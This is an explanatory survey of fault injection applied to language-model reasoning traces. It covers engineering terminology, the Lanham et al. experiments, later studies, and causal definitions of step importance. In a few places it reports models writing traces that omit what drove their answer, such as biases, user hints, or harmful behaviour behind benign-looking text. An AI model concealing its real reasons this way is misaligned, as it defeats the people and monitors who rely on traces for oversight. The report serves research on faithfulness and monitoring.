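# Fault injection as a test of which reasoning steps determine a language model's answer

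## What does it mean to inject a fault into a reasoning trace?

Fault injection tests a computer system by damaging it on purpose. An engineer flips a bit in memory, cuts a network connection or makes a function return an error, then watches whether the system recovers, keeps running despite the fault or breaks. The practice dates back to the 1970s and developed among people who build systems that must keep working when a part fails.

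Researchers now inject faults into the reasoning of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. An experimenter changes one step, for instance by putting a wrong number into a sum, and checks whether the answer changes. The step seems to have mattered if the answer changes, and may have been unused if it doesn't. How much we can trust that inference depends on details of the experiment, many of which reliability engineers had to work out for their own machines decades ago.

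### Reasoning traces

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running calculations on the user's question and everything it has already written. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes before its final answer. A step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence or a block of text between blank lines.

Because the model's own words become part of its input, later steps in a trace can use the results of earlier ones. If one sentence multiplies two numbers, the next can use the product. But the answer doesn't have to depend on the trace. The question stays in the input throughout, and the model computes every token through many layers of arithmetic on numbers that never appear as text. Those layers may already determine the answer, perhaps because the training data contained the problem or because the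 question contained a hint. The model may still write plausible steps that lead to that answer, so the same trace could appear whether or not the answer depends on it.

Evidence collected in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that traces can leave out what produced the answer. Models have given biased answers without mentioning the bias in their traces, and have sometimes ignored the chain of thought altogether when answering. In other experiments, models wrote benign-looking traces while carrying out harmful behaviour. This makes it harder to rely on a monitor, a person or second model that reads traces to detect errors or misbehaviour. Closer reading won't help, because the text looks the same whether or not it reflects what produced the answer, so testing this requires changing the text and seeing what happens to the answer.

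The same paper inserts short pieces of synthetic reasoning into the part of the output where a model does its thinking, and the model then processes them as though it had written them itself. Across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, inserted hints reliably changed the answers. Text placed in a trace can therefore affect what follows, and at least in that sense the trace is more than narration added after the fact. This result doesn't establish whether the steps a model writes unprompted also affect what follows, which is a harder question.

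### Fault injection in engineering

Fault injection traditionally imitated hardware faults, such as a bit that flips when a particle strikes a chip. Early experimenters shorted connections on circuit boards, and later ones bombarded chips with radiation. According to *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023), a growing number of tools now imitate software bugs instead, either by altering a program's code before it runs or by corrupting its instructions and memory while it runs. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys how these methods evolved, and one of its main concerns is how closely injected faults resemble real ones. Engineers at Netflix applied fault injection to live services with a set of tools called the Simian Army. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to these tools and describes it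 as the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a production system to check that the whole system withstands it.

Injecting faults makes them repeatable. This is useful because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of language models that exchange messages with one another.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault from its consequences. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers to its users deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

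An active fault produces an error, the error spreads through the system, and the system fails if the error reaches the service that users receive. Often, a fault does not lead to failure. It can lie dormant because the system never uses the faulty part. An error can sit in state that the service never needs, or a later operation can overwrite it. Redundancy can also compensate for an error, even redundancy that no designer intended, which Avižienis and colleagues consider difficult if not impossible to keep out of a system. Masking is any process that keeps an injected fault from changing the final result.

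An invented example shows how the terms apply to a reasoning trace. A model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 14 boxes of 6 and gives away 9. The model writes that 14 × 6 = 84, then that 84 − 9 = 75, and answers 75. The experimenter changes 84 to 74 and has the model continue from there. The altered number is the fault. If the model next writes 74 − 9 = 65, it has used the wrong number in later reasoning, which is the error. An answer of 65 is the failure. If the model instead writes that 14 × 6 is 84 and answers 75, it has masked the fault.

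In engineering, a failure is a departure from correct service, but in a trace experiment it is a final answer that differs from the one the model would have given without the fault, whether or not that original answer was right. A fault that changes a wrong answer to the correct one therefore counts as a failure, because the experiment is meant to find what the original answer depended on, even if that answer was wrong.

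### The parts of an experiment

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes of fault-tolerant computers in order to validate the mechanisms that were supposed to protect them. Out of that work came a standard description of an experiment, which Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, set out as four sets:

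- *F*, the faults to inject;
- *A*, the activations, meaning the data the system processes during the test, which determine whether it ever uses the faulty part;
- *R*, the readouts, or what the experimenter records;
- *M*, the measures computed from all of these.

Each experiment is one point in the space *F* × *A* × *R*, and a measure summarises many points. The most important measure to these engineers was coverage, the probability that the protection works given that a fault has occurred. To avoid bias in the estimate, the 1993 paper recommends statistically sampling both *F* and *A* from the faults and workloads the system will meet in operation. The set of fault types stated for an experiment is called its fault model, and the experiment's results hold only relative to that model.

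| Term | In a computer system | In a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A flipped bit, a crashed server, a bug | The deliberate change made to a step |
| Error | Corrupted internal state | Wrong content that later reasoning takes over |
| Failure | Service that deviates from correct service | A final answer that differs from the fault-free one |
| Faults (*F*) | The types and locations of damage | The kinds of change, and the steps that receive them |
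| Activations (*A*) | The workload that exercises the faulty part | The questions posed, and the reasoning that follows the fault |
| Readouts (*R*) | Error signals, outputs, timings | The later steps and the final answer |
| Measures (*M*) | Coverage, delay before detection | The share of rollouts (sampled continuations to an answer) that end differently |

Activation is the fault-injection term that fits reasoning traces least well. An engineer can often tell whether any instruction read a corrupted register. A language model processes every token in its input, so a changed sentence always changes some of the model's internal values, and every written fault is active in a weak sense. That doesn't show that the model uses the sentence. The experimenter sees only the later text and the answer, and an error could in principle affect the answer without appearing in the later text.

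Engineers commonly compare a faulty run with a "golden run", the same program on the same input with no fault. This works when fault-free runs are all alike. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* argues that it is unsound for multithreaded programs, because their threads can interleave differently each time. Language models pose the same problem because they normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different traces and sometimes different answers. In a study of hardware faults, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) avoids this by making the model always take its highest-scoring token, so that each prompt has exactly one fault-free output. An experimenter who leaves the randomness in has to run the model many times both with and without the fault, and compare how often each answer comes up.

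### A test used backwards

The mapping in the table omits a difference in purpose. Engineers inject faults to find out whether a system survives them and whether its safeguards work. They usually have the system's design and know what each component is for. Nobody has the design of a reasoning trace, so researchers use whether the answer changes after a fault as evidence of what the altered step was doing.

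When Arlat and colleagues (1993) estimate coverage for activated faults, they class a run in which the injected fault never became active as "non-significant", because it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. But for someone studying a reasoning trace, a fault that affects nothing after it may be the most interesting result, because it suggests that the step contributed nothing.

An unchanged answer only suggests that the model didn't rely on the altered step, because the model may have repaired the error or had the same information from elsewhere. This matters less to an engineer, for whom a system surviving a fault is good news almost regardless of how it did so. A changed answer is ambiguous too. Replacing 84 with 74 removes a correct number and adds a wrong one, and the wrong number may change the answer even in a trace where deleting 84 would not have.

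Engineers sometimes use injected faults to identify causes. *CSNAKE* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool for finding failures that sustain themselves, like an Amazon outage in July 2024. In that outage, a cluster manager put too many small pieces of data on a few servers, whose status reports grew so large that they arrived late. The manager treated these servers as dead and moved their data elsewhere just as unevenly, which overloaded the next ones. The tool runs the same test with and without an injected fault and treats any additional fault in the run with the injection as an effect of the injected one. If one test shows that fault 1 causes fault 2, and another shows that fault 2 causes fault 1, the tool joins them into a loop after an approximate check that the conditions behind the two findings can hold together. It found 15 such bugs in five widely used distributed systems,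 and developers have confirmed five of the bugs.

This resembles the trace experiment, which also keeps the input the same, makes one change, and attributes the difference to that change. Qian and colleagues say they know of no earlier fault-injection work that used this counterfactual comparison to analyse how faults spread, so the engineering tradition offers less here than its age would suggest. In their analysis, the causes and effects are both faults. A trace experimenter is looking for something closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call dependence, which ranges from total dependence (any failure of B makes A fail) to complete independence. In a trace experiment, A is the answer and B is the step.

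### Hardware, activations and text

An experimenter can introduce faults into a running language model's hardware and stored numbers, its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes to produce each token), or its written text. Studies of all three are called fault injection, and their results are easy to confuse.

Fault injection began with hardware. Radiation, voltage changes and heat occasionally flip bits in chips, and *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how these errors affect language models. The researchers flipped bits in the operands of randomly chosen instructions while six small models (124 million to 3.2 billion parameters) ran on a graphics processor. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight faults per run. Averaged over the models, the share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6%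 with eight.

"Abnormal" covers both silent corruption, in which the model finishes but at least one token differs from the fault-free output, and crashes. As faults accumulate, crashes make up most of the abnormal outcomes and silent corruption levels off, possibly because runs that would have ended in wrong text crash first. The 85.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model's answer is wrong. Crashes also have no counterpart in reasoning traces, because a false sentence cannot make a processor access an illegal memory address.

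The rise is about what we would expect if the faults acted independently. In that case, if each fault had a 21.7% chance of causing a problem, eight faults would cause at least one problem 1 − 0.783⁸ of the time, or 85.9%. The averages may hide differences between models, but they show no sign that the faults make one another worse. We have much less reason to expect the steps of an argument to be independent, because later steps build on earlier ones.

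The effect of a single bit flip depends heavily on its position. Chai and colleagues describe a flip that turned a value of about 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. It changed bit 30 of a 32-bit number, the top bit of the exponent, which multiplied the value by 2¹²⁸. Flips at that position silently corrupted the output in up to 24.2% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. The neighbouring bit 31 holds only the sign, and later operations often absorb the change. Averaging over random positions would have hidden these differences. Averaging over the steps of a reasoning trace would similarly hide the effect of one step that matters among thirty that don't.

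Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per trial, either in a model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) or in an activation just after the model had computed it. Across three models and thirteen sets of tasks, average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks that require longer output. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the models solved with written reasoning, average accuracy fell from 61.2% to between 59.0% and 60.5%, depending on the kind of fault and its timing. Most single flips evidently had no effect on the answer, although accuracy understates the disturbance a little because it misses answers that changed from one wrong value to another.

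In their explanation, a fault in an activation affects one pass through the model. If the chosen token is still the same, generation mostly proceeds as before. If the token changes, the numerical fault has put a wrong token in the text. The model takes that token as input from then on, so everything it generates afterward can change.

Bit flips are random damage, but interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, change activations deliberately. They overwrite them with chosen values, such as those the same model computed for a different question, to find out which internal parts a result depends on. Their aim is much like that of the trace experimenters, but their results concern parts of the network rather than the sentences a monitor reads.

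A fault in the written text has a meaning, which no flipped bit has. *FACT-E* (2026) uses five kinds:

- operation errors, which alter an operator in a calculation;
- conceptual swaps, which substitute one concept for another;
- misgeneralisations, which draw too broad a conclusion;
- reordered logic;
- contradictions, which bring in information at odds with the premises.

A model can detect any of these faults by checking them against the question and the surrounding steps, so the wording of a fault matters in a way that has no parallel in hardware.

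An advantage of intervening on text is that a standard language model has no separate record of who wrote it. Given the same settings, the model's next token depends only on the tokens before it. If the model would sometimes have written 14 × 6 = 74, inserting that error puts it in the same state as if it had written the error itself. But if the model would almost never have produced an inserted sentence, its reaction may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily reasons.

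As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full engineering design to reasoning traces. Such a study would declare a fault model based on the mistakes models really make, choose questions and steps by sampling, check whether later reasoning incorporated each fault, and estimate coverage with its uncertainty. The most likely exceptions are two papers from September 2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) and *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026). The first tries several strategies for perturbing a trace and reports 36.8% error propagation for one it calls confidence injection. Fuller versions of the design exist for agents, systems in which a model operates external tools, but they test something else. For example, Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) declares ten classes of fault and records their effects independently of the software under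 test, but it fixes the model's proposals in advance, so it doesn't test the reasoning behind them.

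## What happens when an error is written into a model's reasoning?

An error written into a reasoning trace sometimes changes the model's answer, and how often depends heavily on the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first full version of the experiment, on a 175-billion-parameter model further trained to act as a helpful assistant. That model is long out of date, but later researchers have kept reusing the design. They usually describe the goal as measuring faithfulness, meaning how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer.

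### The 2023 experiments

The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, ranging from school science to algebra and formal logic. For each question, the researchers sampled 100 reasoning traces and split them into sentences, counting each sentence as a step. The traces averaged four sentences. After each trace, the researchers sent a new message asking the model for the single most likely answer given everything above it.

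The researchers then interfered with the traces in four ways. The simplest was truncation, in which they cut a trace after each sentence in turn and immediately asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives the same answer as it does after the full trace, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect the answer.

In one experiment, a second model without assistant training rewrote a single sentence of the reasoning so that it contained an error. The new sentence replaced the original, all later sentences were deleted, and the first model wrote the rest. In this method, called a regenerated continuation, the first model can build on the mistake, correct it or ignore it. An in-place edit leaves the later sentences as they were, including any that state the original answer. That can distort the result, since *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that when traces end with an explicit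 answer line, corruption tests detect where the answer text appears rather than where the computation happens.

One of the paper's examples asks what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2% and picks option D. The faulty sentence gives the second figure as 20% instead of 24%. The model continues from there, calculates that 20% of 30% is 6%, and finds that 6% isn't an option. It then picks option C, 4.67%, without going back to the 24% given in the question.

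Lanham and colleagues use this example to illustrate that a model often picks the closest option when its result isn't listed. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have answered D again, and the experiment would have recorded no effect even though the fault changed all the arithmetic after it. Having few options can therefore hide a fault's effect in multiple-choice questions.

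The other two interventions tested less obvious ways a trace could mislead a reader. A model's choice of words might carry useful information that a human wouldn't see. To test this, the researchers had a language model reword the opening sentences of each trace without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, so the exact wording was probably not what made the reasoning useful. They didn't reword whole traces, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the model would have repeated it.

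A longer trace also gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the words in it. To test whether the extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning, the researchers replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. Accuracy didn't rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly. Nobody had trained the model to use dots, so the result doesn't rule out that some model could benefit from them.

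### The area over the curve

The researchers summarised the results of both the truncation and added-mistake tests with a score called the area over the curve. For truncation, they plotted how often the model gives its original answer against how much of the trace it has seen. The score is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 100%. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, approximate the same area by adding up trapezoids.

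Suppose a model writes four-step traces. It gives its eventual answer 40% of the time with no trace, 50% after one step, 60% after two, 80% after three and 100% after all four. The gaps below 100% are 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 percentage points. The average gap across the four intervals is (55 + 45 + 30 + 10) ÷ 4 = 35 points, for a score of 0.35. A score of 0 would mean the model always gave the same answer, no matter how much of the trace it saw.

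For added mistakes, the horizontal axis shows how much of the trace comes before the mistake, and the curve shows how often the answer stays the same. The score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake. Lanham and colleagues calculate it separately for traces of each length and weight the results by how common each length is. Because the score is an average over steps, it can be low even when a single step matters.

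| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Truncation score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
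| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning changed about half its answers on AQuA and about one in fourteen on ARC Easy. Without a reasoning trace, the model could correctly answer 96% of the ARC Easy questions but only 28% of the AQuA questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that mistakes changed fewer answers on ARC Easy because a trace was rarely necessary there, although they also consider that algebra and logic problems may tie the conclusion more visibly to the steps.

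A reasoning trace can affect answers without improving them. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA has the second-highest scores in the table. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, and inserted mistakes still changed a fair number of answers.

The added-mistake scores are higher than the truncation scores on every task, which may be because wrong information does more damage than missing information. But the model also samples a new continuation each time, so its answer can change even without an added mistake. For the paraphrase test, the researchers plotted how often two independent traces agree by chance. They didn't subtract a similar baseline from the added-mistake scores, so even the 0.07 on ARC Easy could partly be ordinary variation. They also estimate that the second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up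 to a fifth of the rewritten sentences may have contained no real mistake, which would lower the scores.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they checked whether each model's answer changed when it was given the entire trace, instead of injecting mistakes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems with between 2 and 16 numbers, reliance on the trace also fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. Later studies disagree about how far the finding that larger models rely less on their traces holds.

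### How the question and the format change the result

Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the added-mistake test to another Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They used four sets of questions and corrupted three randomly chosen steps, one at a time, in each trace. When the model reasoned in the ordinary way, 9.6% of its answers changed. When it broke the problem into smaller questions and answered them one after another, 28.7% changed. When it answered each smaller question in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then combined the results, 33.6% changed. The model and the questions were the same throughout, so the test partly measures the format in which the model reasons. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8% when the model used separate contexts.

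*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, one of the September 2026 papers mentioned earlier, changes how the experimenter collects the answer. Lanham and colleagues asked for it in a new message, which lets the model work the problem out again from the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead cuts the trace after the corrupted step, lets the model continue from there, and reads the answer from that continuation. It counts a fault as propagated if the model follows it to a wrong answer, and it includes only questions the model originally got right.

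On Google's Gemma-2-9B, a small model, faults propagated in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, the school-level word problems that Huang and colleagues also used. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so faults propagated more often where the model was less accurate. This supports the explanation that Lanham and colleagues proposed for AQuA and ARC Easy.

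The comparison between GSM8K and the other two collections is imperfect because the kind of fault also differed. When only changed numbers are compared, faults propagated 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high, because human annotators decided that some of the supposed failures were correct answers that the software had scored wrongly. In a random sample, they put propagation at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, which is the same order with smaller gaps. A Llama model of similar size also showed this order, but in a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, faults propagated less often on MMLU (2.7%) than on GSM8K (5.1%), possibly because the researchers kept only its longer traces.

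In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first step in traces from a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, let the system continue, and had another model judge whether the original and new final answers meant the same thing. The answer counted as unchanged in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of cases in mathematics and logic. This could suggest that models use their traces for mathematics and ignore them for facts, but the rates are rough at best because the paper gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another.

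The Gemma results don't fit that division by subject. Faults mattered least in easy mathematics. Within MMLU, where all questions share a format, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Whether the model can get the answer without the trace seems to predict propagation better than subject does. GPT-4o can recall many facts that a 9-billion-parameter model can't, which could explain why corrupted reasoning about facts affected the smaller model but not GPT-4o.

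Other recent studies found large differences between models and settings. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models on mathematics problems with five kinds of fault. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when the fault was a wrong calculation, and larger models lost much less. Superfluous steps reduced accuracy by 6% at most, even in the smallest models. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and found that the median effect of corrupting the trace on accuracy was close to zero. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models trained specifically to reason mostly recover from interventions on their traces.

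### Asking for two answers

An unchanged answer has at least two explanations. The model may have failed to take in the altered step, or it may have taken it in but answered from other information. *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* (Saffarini, 2026) tries to separate these by asking the model for two answers, one that follows from the corrupted reasoning and one that it reaches by solving the problem from scratch.

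In the earlier example about pens, a model should answer 65 when asked to follow the corrupted trace and 75 when asked to start from scratch. If it does, it can evidently carry the wrong number through the remaining step and also solve the problem independently. If it answers 75 both times, it hasn't followed the altered step even when asked to.

Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems. Each problem was used with four kinds of fault: a wrong calculation, a reversed inference, a false fact and a deleted step. Of the 1,320 trials, 56.1% were classed as faithful under the protocol. The rate was 35–42% for the smallest models, 50–59% for older ones and 67–69% for the newest. Each model had only 120 trials, so its rate is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the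 gap between the smallest and newest models. A difference between the two companies mostly reflected the age and size of the models tested.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Lanham and colleagues that larger models relied less on their traces. Saffarini instructed the models to follow the corrupted reasoning, and newer models are generally better at following instructions. Some of the rise may therefore come from better instruction-following, with no change in how much the models depend on their traces without such an instruction.

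Only some of the 43.9% of trials that didn't count as faithful are cases of unused reasoning. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines a trace as decorative only if the model's answer stays the same after the fault and the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. The second condition rules out cases where the model couldn't follow the altered text. Roughly a fifth of trials met both conditions, which leaves about a quarter that were neither faithful nor decorative.

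As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the two-answer protocol on the models released since. Lanham's tests are still in use, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) fine-tunes models and measures how far gains on one of these tests carry over to the others.

### Can the models find the error?

Saffarini also showed the models corrupted traces and asked whether the traces contained an error. The models found the error in 4.1% of 1,320 trials with a hint and in 1.5% of 330 trials (about five) without one.

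These numbers depend on a correction to the test. When the traces followed a fixed template of the form "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3", apparent detection rose above 95%. Saffarini attributes this to the template, which let a model succeed by matching strings of text without checking any reasoning. The corrected test showed each model the several paragraphs it had actually written, with the fault inside them. This change in layout was enough to make the models miss almost every fault.

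*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers altered half the reasoning traces, warned the models that a trace might have been changed, and asked whether it had. Accuracy was usually only a little above chance, which was 50%. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of a trace, most results on two of the three sets of questions were no better than chance. Without the warning, accuracy stayed at chance.

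The accuracy near 50% that Napa and colleagues found is compatible with Saffarini's detection rate of 4.1%. A model that never reported a change would be right about every unaltered trace, so it would score 50% in the experiment by Napa and colleagues but 0% on Saffarini's corrupted traces. The alterations also differed. Napa and colleagues inserted irrelevant steps, removed steps and swapped in other models' traces, but didn't insert false calculations.

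When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step and asked where, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. Models therefore detect out-of-place text much more often than subtler changes, which is consistent with Saffarini's experience with the template.

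A model can fail to report an injected error and still answer correctly. In the Gemma experiments on GSM8K, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of continuations and explicitly corrected it in 1.6%. Counting only explicit corrections would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model still answered correctly.

Napa and colleagues couldn't include the leading closed models, because their developers don't let outsiders write the start of a trace for the model to continue. Outsiders can paste a corrupted trace into the question, but the model then treats it as the user's text and may respond differently than it would midway through its own reasoning.

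### What the test can rule out

If faults change answers more often than fresh sampling does, the model had not fixed its answers to the tested questions before the altered step. On AQuA, it would be hard to argue that the traces only justified answers the model had already chosen.

An unchanged answer rules out much less. Khanzadeh takes unchanged answers as proof that traces are "reasoning theater" and that stored knowledge determines the answers. But the paper also reports that the model often identifies the contradiction in a later step and returns to its original view. In those cases, the model may have used the later steps to correct the error, so its answer could still have depended on the trace.

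A changed answer does not show that the trace accurately describes the model's internal process. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* limits its claim to the effect of the written text on the answer. Lanham and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, because they could not independently observe how the model reached an answer.

The test also can't detect an influence that the model never wrote down. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added to each question a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with ordinary reasoning, and by 29.1 points when the model broke the problem into smaller questions within a single context. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Adding mistakes to the reasoning had changed three times as many answers in the second format as in the first. By that measure, the written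 reasoning mattered more in the second format, but it still left out an influence on the answers.

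## When does a step count as carrying weight?

A step carries weight if changing it alters the probability of the final answer. To complete this definition, the experimenter must also specify what happens to the rest of the trace, because that can determine whether the same change to the same step overturns the answer or has no effect.

A longer version of the pen problem shows why. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, and 20 of the pens are faulty. How many good pens does it have? Suppose a model writes this trace:

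1. Multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then subtract the faulty ones.
2. 12 × 8 = 96.
3. 96 − 20 = 76.
4. Check: 10 boxes hold 80 pens and 2 more hold 16, which makes 96, and 96 − 20 = 76.
5. The answer is 76.

The experimenter changes the 96 in step 2 to 98.

### One fault, three experiments

After an in-place edit, steps 3 to 5 still contain 76, and a model asked for its answer will most likely repeat 76. If the model instead regenerates the steps after the edit, it will probably write 98 − 20 = 78 and answer 78, unless it catches the mistake when it checks its work.

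The experimenter can also ask for an early answer right after the altered step, as in the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses early answers to track a model's prediction from step to step. In the pen example, the model would have to subtract 20 without writing anything down. It might answer 78, or it might ignore the 98 and calculate 76 from the question.

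| Design | What follows the altered step 2 | Likely answer | Apparent weight of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place edit | The original steps 3 to 5 | 76 | None |
| Regenerated continuation, check misses the error | New steps that use 98 | 78 | Full |
| Regenerated continuation, check catches the error | New steps that restore 96 | 76 | None |
| Early answer | Nothing | 78 or 76 | Full or none |

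Statisticians have names for these differences. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The *total effect* of the drug is the difference it makes when patients take aspirin as they normally would. A *direct effect* is the difference it makes while something holds their aspirin intake fixed. If the intake stays at whatever level each patient would have chosen without the drug, Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect:

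E(Y with the drug, aspirin as it would be without the drug) − E(Y without the drug)

Here Y is the outcome and E is its average. In the pen example, the altered number corresponds to the drug and the later steps correspond to the aspirin. A regenerated continuation measures the total effect, because the later steps can change in response to the fault. An in-place edit measures the natural direct effect, because the later steps stay as they were when step 2 contained 96.

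The natural direct effect is hard to measure in people because, as Pearl points out, it would require testing the same patient with and without the treatment. In a language model it is the easy effect to measure, since the experimenter already has the steps that followed 96 and only has to paste them after 98. This convenience may partly explain why in-place edits are common, but they aren't the right test for every purpose.

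Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, even though the treatment works. Step 2 may be similar, since nearly everything it contributes to the answer passes through step 3, and holding step 3 fixed removes that contribution. The in-place result correctly describes how a model reads the finished trace, but explaining how the model came to write 76 requires the total effect.

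An experimenter can also do the reverse, leaving 96 in step 2 but following it with the steps the model writes after 98. This measures the natural *indirect* effect, the part that passes through the later text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) splits effects this way on a larger scale, treating a hint in the question as the cause and the whole trace as the intermediate. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was placed in metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was made of black squares. For one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was consistently negative, so the trace seems to have made the model less likely to give the hinted answer. How much of an influence passes through the written reasoning therefore varies even within one model.

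### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

In law and in most fault-injection studies of traces, the usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this the "but-for" test. It tests whether a step is necessary for the answer, but one can also test whether the step is sufficient, meaning that inserting it would bring about the answer.

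*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) gives the standard probabilistic definitions of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity, P(y′ₓ′ | x, y), is the probability that y would not have occurred if x had not, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have occurred if x had, given that neither did.

In the pens example, necessity is the share of runs with 96 in step 2 and 76 as the answer that would have ended differently if step 2 had been wrong. Sufficiency is the share of runs with both step 2 and the answer wrong whose answer would have changed to 76 if step 2 had said 96. Step 2 would not be necessary if the model always caught errors in its check, and it would not be sufficient if the model often got the subtraction wrong.

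A sufficiency test on its own favours steps that only state the result. Step 5 is sufficient for the answer 76 because the model can copy the number from it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, therefore delete steps that reveal the answer by themselves. They then look for the shortest set of remaining steps that leads to the correct answer in at least four of five samples and that the model would have been reasonably likely to write. With their best method, these sets averaged between 18% and 31% of the reasoning needed to reach the answer, depending on the model and the mathematics dataset.

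Necessity tests that delete one step at a time give an even starker result. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), deleting a single step left the answer unchanged for more than 90% of steps, in all four models and at every level of difficulty. This doesn't show that 90% of the text is padding, because an answer can stay the same when any one step is removed but change when all of those steps are removed together.

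### When two steps each suffice

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, either match alone would burn down the whole forest. Under the but-for test, neither match is then a cause, because if one were removed, the other would still burn the forest. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the other version, it takes both matches to burn the forest, so each passes the test.

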